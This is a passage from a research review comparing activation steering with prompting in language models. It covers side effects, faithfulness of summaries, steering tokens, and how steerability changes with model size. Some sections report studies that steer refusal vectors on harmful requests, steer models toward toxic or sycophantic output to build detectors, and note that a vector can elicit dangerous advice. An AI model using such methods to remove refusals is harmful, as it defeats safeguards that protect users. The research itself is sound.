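*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) later reported that a better choice of features nearly tripled the autoencoder score. The difference of means was one of the best methods for detecting from the activations whether a text contained a concept, but it couldn't reliably make the model write about that concept.

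To find out what prompts do better, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, ran the same answer through a model with and without the instruction that had produced it. The difference in activations was large at some tokens and close to zero at others, whereas a constant vector pushes equally at every token. They therefore trained a replacement for the prompt that makes this change at each layer:

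$$x' = x + \alpha\,\max(0,\; w\cdot x + b)\,z$$

The direction $z$ is the same for every token, while $w$ and $b$ determine how strongly to push each one, much like the gate in DSAS. Training adjusts all three until the activations match those of the prompted model. On AxBench, this method scored 0.87 with the smaller Gemma model and 1.12 with the larger one, while prompting scored 0.73 and 1.08. The method scored higher because the models expressed the concept more strongly, but the smaller model's answers became noticeably less relevant.

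Yang and colleagues then tested 23 methods on the same two models and averaged eleven side effects in areas such as knowledge, mathematics, refusals and social bias. No activation steering method expressed the target more strongly than a prompt without also causing more side effects. The average weights all eleven equally, so a developer with other priorities might rank the methods differently. The table shows some results for the smaller model. The first three columns of figures show changes in scores that range from 0 to 2, and the last shows the share of the gain in the combined score that remained in four other languages.

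| Method | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency | Gain kept in other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 100% |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 92% |
| Heyman and Vandeputte's method | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 92% |
| Difference of means | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 46% |

Steering still has one practical advantage, because a developer can adjust its strength continuously instead of relying on words such as "slightly" and "much" in a prompt.

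### Invented facts in summaries

None of these comparisons checked whether an answer stayed faithful to a source, which is what the clinic's patients need most. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2026) steered summaries of chats, news articles and scientific papers, so they could compare each summary with its source. They steered 13 models with difference-of-means vectors for topic, sentiment, readability and toxicity.

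As the steering strength increased, the models first invented facts that suited the target, such as good news that was not in the article. At higher strengths, they repeated words associated with the target. Sentiment vectors caused more invented facts than readability vectors did. Formality, like readability, is a matter of style, so steering it may also cause fewer invented facts than steering sentiment.

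Steering could shift sentiment further than prompting, at least on a small model. When Llama 1B summarised news, the average sentiment, on a scale from −1 to 1, was −0.08 with a neutral prompt and 0.27 with a prompt that asked for optimism. Steering raised it to 0.20 at strength 1 and 0.79 at strength 2. The prompt hardly affected quality, whereas steering an 8-billion-parameter Llama model began to reduce quality once the strength of the sentiment vector passed 1.5.

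Combining a prompt with moderate steering gave the best balance. On a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, a prompt plus steering at a strength of 0.5 shifted sentiment about as far as steering alone did at 1.5. At high strengths, however, the combination did more damage than steering alone. Heyman and Vandeputte also found that adding a single-layer version of their method to written formatting instructions raised compliance from 86% to 93% on Gemma 2 9B, with almost no loss of coherence. On a Mistral model, compliance rose from 62% to 86%, but coherence fell from 81.5 to 75.5 out of 100.

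Automatic quality scores can miss errors that would matter to the clinic. In one example from Braun and colleagues, a neutral summary opens with the United States "just five days away" from causing an economic disaster. With both a prompt for simple language and a readability vector, the summary opens with the country "close to" causing a big economic problem. The new sentence is easier to read and isn't false, but it leaves out the deadline.

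### Prompts miss their targets too

A prompt can outperform steering and still be imprecise. Chang and colleagues use a plot of reading level against length to illustrate the two measures introduced with the clinic example, miscalibration (the wrong amount of change) and unwanted change. A user asks a model to make "Cats are animals" harder to read and a little longer. The model answers, "Say, felines are totally like, a whole other sort of animal, you know?" On the plot, the request is an arrow towards harder and slightly longer text. The answer is much longer but no harder to read, so it misses both along the arrow (miscalibration) and at right angles to it (unwanted change).

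Their main test used 2,048 requests, each to change three of four attributes: reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. Llama 3.3 70B had a median error of 0.45, compared with 0.77 for attribute levels picked at random. Its median score for unwanted change was 0.72, so a typical rewrite moved about as far sideways as it did in the requested direction. Some of this sideways movement came from making the three requested changes in the wrong proportions, rather than from making changes that weren't requested.

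Models also did worse on unusual combinations. The same model had an error of 0.40 when asked to raise or lower difficulty and formality together, and 0.54 when asked to move them in opposite directions.

More detailed prompts brought the size of the requested change closer to the target but left large side effects. Generating several rewrites and keeping the best one worked better. With four attempts, Llama 3.1 8B had a lower median error (0.40) than GPT-4.1 had with one (0.43). But doubling the number of attempts never reduced the error by more than about 0.03.

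Chang and colleagues then fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning, using the size of the error as a penalty. They simplified the task to two attributes, difficulty and formality, and asked the model to change only one. The table gives average results on new texts.

| Version | Total error | Wrong amount | Unwanted change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
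| Before training, best of 128 attempts | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
| Trained on total error | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |
| Trained only on the amount | 0.210 | 0.542 | 0.366 |
| Trained only on unwanted change | 0.386 | 1.463 | 0.025 |

Training on the total error largely corrected the amount but did not reduce unwanted change. The figure for unwanted change before training is misleadingly low because it includes the 135 texts that the untrained model copied. If each copy counted as zero, the average for the other texts was about 0.17, so training made little difference either way. The last two rows show that training to reduce only one part of the error makes the other worse.

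Chang and colleagues also report that training nearly closed the gap in unwanted change between easy and hard combinations of attributes, and take this as a sign of more independent control. But the gap closed mainly because unwanted change rose on the easy combinations, from 0.216 to 0.322, while it fell only from 0.330 to 0.317 on the hard ones.

### Learned tokens for several instructions at once

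The clinic might want an answer in Spanish, in two sentences and under 50 words. Models often fail to follow several written instructions at once, and adding several steering vectors can have unexpected effects. *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens* (Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method between prompting and steering vectors. A steering token is a trained vector that the model receives after the prompt as if it were one more token, although it doesn't correspond to any text.

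To train a token for Spanish, they run the same frozen model twice, once with the written instruction $I$ and once with the token's vector $e$ in its place. Gradient descent adjusts only $e$, to minimise

$$D_{KL}\big(p(\cdot\mid x, I)\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid x, e)\big)$$

where $x$ is the prompt and each $p$ is the model's distribution over the tokens of the answer. The researchers then freeze these behaviour tokens and train one more token, which goes between two of them and means "and". A penalty keeps its vector close to a right angle with the others, so that it doesn't turn into another behaviour.

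The method covers 15 behaviours that a program can check, such as language, word count and capitalisation. The researchers trained the joining token without four of them. The table shows how often answers from Qwen3 8B met every requirement in combinations that included at least one of these four.

| Method | Two behaviours | Three behaviours |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive activation addition | 0.5% | 0.1% |
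| Merged LoRA adapters | 44.8% | 17.6% |
| Written instructions | 71.8% | 54.0% |
| Steering tokens, no joining token | 62.1% | 33.2% |
| Steering tokens with joining token | 76.9% | 59.5% |
| The same plus written instructions | 76.3% | 62.9% |

The joining token generalised to three behaviours, although it was trained only on pairs. Activation addition scored near zero on word limits and letter case. These requirements are as exact as specific wording, so the scores fit the SteerEval result that a fixed vector cannot produce exact wording.

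The advantage over written instructions is less consistent on other models. On a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, tokens alone met all three requirements 39.5% of the time, instructions alone 40.2%, and the two together 52.9%. Token order also affects accuracy. With three behaviours on Qwen3 8B, the best and worst orders differed by an average of 25.5 points, compared with 18.1 for written instructions. The study didn't test tone, so it is unknown whether a formality token would work as well as one for Spanish.

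### Internal states that no prompt produces

*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that, under its assumptions, the probability that a steered activation exactly equals the activation for any prompt is zero. Even if a vector and a prompt both make the clinic's answers more formal, they would therefore almost never put the model in the same internal state.

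A model with a limited context can receive only a finite number of prompts, while its activations lie in a continuous space. Suppose each activation is a single number, and three prompts produce 0.3, 1.1 and 2.6. Steering can turn one of these exactly into another only by adding or subtracting 0.8, 1.5 or 2.3. A steering vector drawn at random from a continuous range has zero probability of equaling any of these six values, counting both signs.

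A difference of means comes from the model's own activations, so it isn't random. The proof therefore treats the squared distance between a steered activation and a prompt's activation as a function of the model's weights. If the model is built from sufficiently smooth functions, this distance is either zero for every set of weights or non-zero for almost all of them. Mishra and colleagues construct a set of weights for which it isn't zero, so it must be non-zero for almost all sets of weights.

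The argument also assumes that training began from random weights and ran for a finite number of steps, and that each side of the contrast contains at least two examples. With one formal and one casual example, adding the full difference to the casual activation would exactly reproduce the formal activation. Someone could also design a vector to match another prompt's activation at one token, but the steered and prompted activations would almost surely differ at the next.

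In experiments on three small models, an algorithm that recovers a prompt from its activations worked on unsteered activations but failed at the first token on steered ones. Replacing each steered activation with the closest one that a real token could produce usually recovered the original prompt. The steering vector had moved the activations away from those of the original prompt without bringing them close to those of a different prompt.

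The proof is about exact equality between activations, which is a strict standard. An earlier theorem that the proof relies on implies that even two prompts asking for "slightly more formal" and "a little more formal" text almost surely produce different activations. The proof doesn't rule out steered activations that are very close to a prompt's, or different activations that lead to the same text. It also doesn't account for rounding in real computers, although the researchers saw the same pattern in a model with heavily rounded weights.

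How closely steering reproduces a prompt's effect depends on the method. Heyman and Vandeputte measured this on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model steered towards sycophancy. From layer 10 onwards, their trained method matched the effect of a prompt more closely than a second prompt with the same meaning did. Adding a constant vector at a single layer left the model further from the prompt's effect at that layer than not steering it, though the difference shrank in later layers.

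Mishra and colleagues conclude that developers should test prompting and steering separately. If a vector makes a model give dangerous advice, a user may not be able to get the same advice by prompting. If the clinic has checked that its model keeps dates correct when prompted for formal answers, it still has to check the dates when a vector makes the answers formal.

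## Whether larger models are harder to steer

If the clinic moves to a larger model, it will probably need a new formality vector, because a larger model's residual stream usually has more dimensions. Some researchers have found that steering vectors lose their effect as models grow, while others have found no clear change or that the effect increases. They disagree partly because they measure steering strength differently.

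### The evidence for a decline

The most direct evidence comes from Ali, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*. They steered the chat versions of Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, using questions such as "Can you help me steal money?" with one answer that refuses and one that agrees. They added a difference-of-means vector for refusal at one layer at a time, tried every layer, and recorded how much the rate of refusal changed. The vector worked best about 40% of the way through the layers. Its effect at the best layer shrank with size, which they summarised as

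$$y = 0.081 + 2.4\,e^{-0.42x}$$

where $y$ is the peak effect and $x$ is the number of parameters in billions. The formula gives about 0.21 for the 7-billion-parameter model, 0.09 for the 13-billion one and 0.08 for the largest.

Ali and colleagues fitted the formula's three constants to only three model sizes, so the fit is weak evidence of a general law. A curve of this shape can pass through almost any three points that fall steeply and then level off, and there was no fourth model to test it on. If $y$ is a change in probability, the formula also gives impossible values, above 1, for models with fewer than about 2.3 billion parameters. Almost all of the decline lies between 7 and 13 billion parameters, and the curve never drops below 0.081, so it does not predict that steering will stop working in larger models.

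The study covers one behaviour in one family of models, and it did not test stronger vectors on the larger models. A ceiling effect could also explain some of the decline. Adding one point to the logit gap raises a probability of 0.50 to 0.73, but a probability of 0.95 only to 0.98. If the larger models already gave refusal a higher probability, the same change in the logits would have a much smaller measured effect.

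Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation*, compared OLMo 2 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. They wanted bad answers for training safety detectors, so they steered both models towards toxicity, sycophancy, hallucination and contradicting a source document. They built vectors for each behaviour in four ways, giving 16 configurations, and tried each at ten strengths. Each configuration's score combined steering success, coherence and variety of vocabulary.

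The correlation between size and score was negative in 14 of the 16 configurations, but with only two models, this means only that the larger one had the lower average, by however little. The smaller model was significantly better in 8 configurations and the larger one in 2, while the other 6 were inconclusive. The smaller model also had the higher average for steering success alone, so the result doesn't depend entirely on coherence or variety.

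However, both models received the same ten multipliers. If the larger model works best at other strengths, its average over those ten will be low even if its best setting is as good as the smaller model's. Deshpande and colleagues limit their conclusion to OLMo. They also found stronger steering mostly shortened the smaller model's answers and lengthened the larger one's, so the clinic couldn't assume that a length check on one model would hold for the other.

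### How raw strength can create a trend

The same multiplier can produce a different push, relative to the residual stream, in each model. Suppose a small model's residual stream has a typical length of 40 and its formality vector has a length of 8, while a larger model's stream has a typical length of 100 and its vector has a length of 12. At a multiplier of 1, the push is 20% of the stream's length in the small model and 12% in the large one, so the large model will probably seem harder to steer. If the large model's vector had a length of 30 instead, the push would be 30% and the large model would probably seem easier to steer.

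Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, found that this problem can help create a spurious trend. They audited 17 models with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. For each of 24 concepts, such as Paris, they built a difference-of-means vector from sentences about the concept and neutral sentences. They measured how far the vector raised the log-probability of related words, such as "Eiffel", relative to words for a paired concept, such as Tokyo.

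The first, cruder procedure used a raw multiplier, a fixed layer and the probability of a single first token. Across five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, its effect grew steadily with size. This doesn't show that larger models are easier to steer, because one unit of the multiplier was a push of 12% to 27% of the residual stream, depending on the model, with no consistent relation to size.

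To make the pushes comparable, they scaled each vector to a chosen fraction $c$ of the residual stream:

$$h' = h + c\,\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{d}{\lVert d\rVert}$$

Here $h$ is the residual stream, $d$ is the concept's vector, and the double bars mean length. With $c = 0.2$, the pushes in the earlier example have lengths of 8 and 20, each 20% of the length of that model's stream.

Larger models can appear harder to steer when every model is steered at the same relative depth and strength. When the researchers fixed the layer at two-thirds of the model's depth and set $c$ to 1, 50%, 88%, 25%, 50% and 25% of concepts passed their controls, from the smallest model to the largest. To pass, a concept's vector had to favour its own words, its partner's vector had to do the reverse, and random vectors had to do neither. When the researchers instead chose the layer and strength on some of the concepts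 and tested them on the rest, the shares were 71%, 100%, 79%, 79% and 75%.

With settings chosen this way, the effect rose by 0.31 for each doubling of size (95% confidence interval −0.11 to 0.73). Over the roughly 4.5 doublings from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, that interval corresponds to anything from a fall of 0.5 to a rise of 3.3, compared with an average effect of 12 across the five models. Steerability could therefore be constant or grow by more than a quarter of that average. Wu, Zhao and Chen call this the absence of a detectable trend, not evidence that there is none. They estimate that ruling out a slope of 0.3 would take three to four times as many concepts or models.

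The interval may also be too narrow. It reflects variation between concepts but not between training runs, and each Qwen3 model comes from a separate run. A second analysis with half as many prompts per concept gave the same slope, but its interval ran from −2.87 to 4.05, which includes a steep fall. The researchers attribute the extra width to the smaller number of prompts. But halving the prompts would normally widen an interval by a factor of about 1.4 at most, and this one is eight times as wide.

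Steering had a significant effect in all five models with 24 to 72 billion parameters, but it's less clear whether the effect weakens as models get larger. The table compares each family's largest model with a smaller one, using the audit's measure of the effect.

| Family | Smaller model | Effect | Larger model | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 14B | 13.1 | 32B | 4.9 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8B | 11.0 | 70B | 4.5 |
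| Mistral | 8B | 7.0 | 24B | 5.5 |
| Gemma 2 | 9B | 21.0 | 27B | 22.9 |

In three of the four families, the larger model has the smaller effect. Wu, Zhao and Chen don't treat this as a trend, because they tried fewer layers and strengths on the larger models and could have missed the best ones. But the shorter search included 80% depth, the depth chosen for all five smaller Qwen3 models, so it may not explain the whole difference. The audit is good evidence against a sharp decline in effect up to 14 billion parameters, but leaves the question open for larger models.

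### Results that point the other way

*Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study of 512 concepts including fears, moods and personas, concluded that newer, larger models are more steerable. However, these models may be easier to steer because of newer training methods rather than their size. The Pythia models allow a cleaner comparison because they share their training data. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* reports that the number of steerable concepts in these models, out of 23, rose from 5 at 160 million parameters to 9 at 6.9 billion.

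In *Steering the Language Axis*, Srivastav (2026) tested whether a vector could change the output language of seven models with about 1 to 27 billion parameters. For each pair of languages, he used principal component analysis to find the direction that best separated them, and set the steering strength to a multiple of the average distance between them in that model. All four models with 8 to 12 billion parameters reached complete control between English and Chinese in both directions with at least one combination of layer and strength.

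The best setting is a poor measure of how easy it is to find one that works. Srivastav also calculated the share of all steered outputs, across every layer and strength, that were in the right language without heavy repetition.

| Model | English to Chinese | Chinese to English |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 28.8% | 51.8% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 6.6% | 82.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 14.7% | 46.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.7% | 36.5% |

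The larger Qwen model was much harder to steer into Chinese than the smaller one, and much easier to steer into English. The Llama models differed less. On a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters, steering into English remained strong and steering into Chinese was weaker, although Srivastav tested only some of its layers. A single steerability score for each model would hide this difference between languages. The outputs were only 40 tokens long, so steering would still count as successful if the model drifted back to its original language later in a longer answer.

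### Models that correct themselves mid-answer

Some models break off a bad answer and start again while the steering vector is still being applied. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) studied this in five Llama and Gemma models in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*. They asked each model to explain something, such as how to calculate a probability, while adding a sparse autoencoder feature for an unrelated subject at every token. In one trial with a feature for body positions, Llama 3.3 70B began to explain probability in terms of standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a much better explanation, apart from a stray reference to optics.

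The researchers used 38 requests and ran 4,500 to 5,000 steered trials on each model. They adjusted the steering strength for each feature until first attempts averaged 30 out of 100, so that every model was disrupted to a similar degree at the start. Claude Haiku 4.5 split each answer wherever the model openly started again, and scored every attempt. A trial counted as resistance if the last attempt scored higher than the first.

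Llama 3.3 70B restarted its answer in 7.4% of trials and improved it in 3.8%. The other models, which have 2 to 27 billion parameters, each improved their answers in less than 1% of trials. Without steering, no model restarted its answer in any of 7,892 trials. Vectors built from Wikipedia text gave a similar improvement rate on the 70-billion-parameter model, 3.6%, so the effect doesn't depend on sparse autoencoder features.

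The model may start its answer again because it detects the steering vector, or only because it reads its own off-topic text. To find out, the researchers gave an unsteered copy of the model the off-topic opening of a steered answer. The unsteered copy started again in 7% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% for the steered model in the matching test. About 95% of the unsteered copy's corrections succeeded, compared with about 50% of the steered model's. Reading the off-topic text is therefore enough to trigger a correction, and continued steering makes the correction harder.

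It is harder to explain how the model stays on topic after correcting itself. On a separate relevance scale, steered text scored 8.7 on its own, 30.4 when it followed an on-topic passage from an unsteered model, and 54.5 when it followed the model's own correction. Recent on-topic text therefore accounts for about half of the improvement. The rest might come from the wording of the correction, which could be a stronger reminder than an ordinary passage, or from something inside the model.

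There is some evidence that features inside the model contribute to these corrections. The researchers found 26 features whose activity differed between relevant and irrelevant answers. Setting these to zero reduced the rate of successful correction from 3.8% to 2.8%, while setting random features to zero did not reduce it. A prompt can have a much larger effect. When the researchers told the model to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off topic, the rate rose to 14.8%. A clinic that adds such an instruction to keep its model's answers relevant might weaken some of the clinic's own steering.

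McKenzie and colleagues warn that they cannot separate the effects of size, architecture and training. Only one model showed substantial resistance, and Gemma 2 27B showed hardly any, although it is more than ten times the size of the smallest model. They also steered Llama 3.3 70B at 41% of its depth and the other models at 48% to 62%. The measure counts only explicit restarts, so it would miss a smaller model that drifted back to the topic without comment.

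### Possible causes

Ali and colleagues' results don't fit well with their suggestion that a larger model may "drown out" the vector because more layers follow it. The three Llama 2 models have 32, 40 and 80 layers, so a vector added at 40% of the depth has about 19, 24 and 48 layers after it. According to their formula, the effect fell by more than half with the first 5 extra layers and hardly changed with the next 24.

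Later layers do resist small pushes, however. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) rotated the residual stream at an early layer by increasing angles and measured the effect near the top of the model. Small angles had little effect, and earlier work had found that this resistance is stronger when more layers lie in between. Directions for concepts such as gender met slightly less resistance than mixtures of two concepts. Their results imply that an even mixture has to be pushed only about 5% further. They tested models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters and did not look for a trend with size.

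*Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) describes regions of the residual stream within which the output barely changes, and reports that the boundaries between them become sharper in larger models. A sharper boundary could mean that a steering vector does almost nothing up to some strength and then has its full effect, which would make "slightly more formal" difficult to achieve even if "formal" were easy. It does not necessarily mean that the boundary is farther away. Later layers can also amplify a change to the residual stream instead of resisting it.

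The effect of model size may also depend on what the vector is meant to change. For the forum post *Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, Claude tested whether vectors could make Gemma 3 models give wrong answers to factual questions, such as calling a caracara an owl (it is a falcon). The larger models became incoherent before they gave the wrong answer. The post's author suspects that larger models store facts more redundantly, across more layers, so a single vector can't override them. The test used only three questions and the simplest kind of vector, and one reader replied that a different steering method had shown no clear limit on Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 12 billion parameters. If the author is right, larger models' resistance to factual changes would suit the clinic, which wants to change the tone but keep "Friday".

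Self-correction can't explain the Llama 2 result. In that test, the model chose between two labelled answers, so it could not write a wrong one and start again. Even in long answers, only 3.8% of steered answers included a successful open correction. The vectors in that experiment pulled the model towards an irrelevant subject, which is an obvious mistake. A formality vector causes no such obvious mistake, so open corrections are probably even rarer with one.

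Instruction tuning is a more plausible cause, because tuned models often respond less to steering than base models do. Ali and colleagues found that steering away from refusal worked better than steering towards it at all three sizes. They suggest tuning had already pushed the models close to maximum refusal. That explains the difference between the two directions, but it explains the decline with size only if tuning affects larger models more.

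In the audit, the five Qwen3 models that showed no significant trend were base models, which is consistent with tuning causing the decline in Llama 2. But the tuned Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters showed no decline either, with effects of 11.0, 13.1 and 11.0. A proper test would apply the same steering to base and tuned versions of one model family at several sizes.

The best-supported explanation for the conflicting results is that settings suited to one model don't suit another. Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026), in *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, retested the 512 concepts with Llama 3.1 8B, changing only which token's activations they used to build the vectors. Two of the tokens they tried were the chat-format markers that open and close the label before the model's reply. They could steer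 74.5% of fears with the opening marker but only 10.3% with the closing marker. The closing marker worked better for moods, at 99.0% compared with 72.5%.

The earlier study used the closing marker throughout, which gave a success rate of 49.3% over all the concepts. Choosing the token separately at each layer, by how strongly it attended to the text describing the concept, raised the rate to 78.2%. Further changes to the method raised it to about 95%. The model stayed the same size, so someone comparing two sizes could easily mistake the effect of a poor choice of token for a property of the larger model.

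The choice of layer can distort comparisons between model sizes in the same way. *Look Before You Steer* tested refusal-related features at layer 20 of two Gemma 2 models, which is about three-quarters of the way through the 2-billion-parameter model but only about halfway through the 9-billion one. Within the range of strengths tested, 12% of the features failed to reach the target effect in the smaller model and 2.7% failed in the larger one. Moving up two layers in the smaller model raised its failure rate to 27%, a larger change than the difference between the two models.

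A poor choice of layer can't explain the Llama 2 results, because Ali and colleagues tried every layer. They did not search for the best strength, though, so the larger models may only have needed stronger steering. If a first test on a larger model is disappointing, the clinic should search again for the best token, layer and strength, then check the results on new questions, before giving up on steering.

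### The largest models

Among the compared models whose sizes are stated, the largest has 72 billion parameters and most have fewer than 15 billion. The leading commercial models are probably far larger, and outside researchers can't add vectors to them. UC San Diego's *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements* (2026) reports that Beaglehole and colleagues could not test their vectors on closed models such as Claude. Anthropic no longer lets customers change even the temperature, a simpler control, on its newer models.

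In 2024, Anthropic released Golden Gate Claude, a version of Claude 3 Sonnet with an amplified feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. The model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. This shows that steering with a vector could strongly affect one of the leading models of the time. It doesn't show whether a larger model would have needed more amplification, or whether less amplification could have produced an occasional, relevant mention of the bridge.
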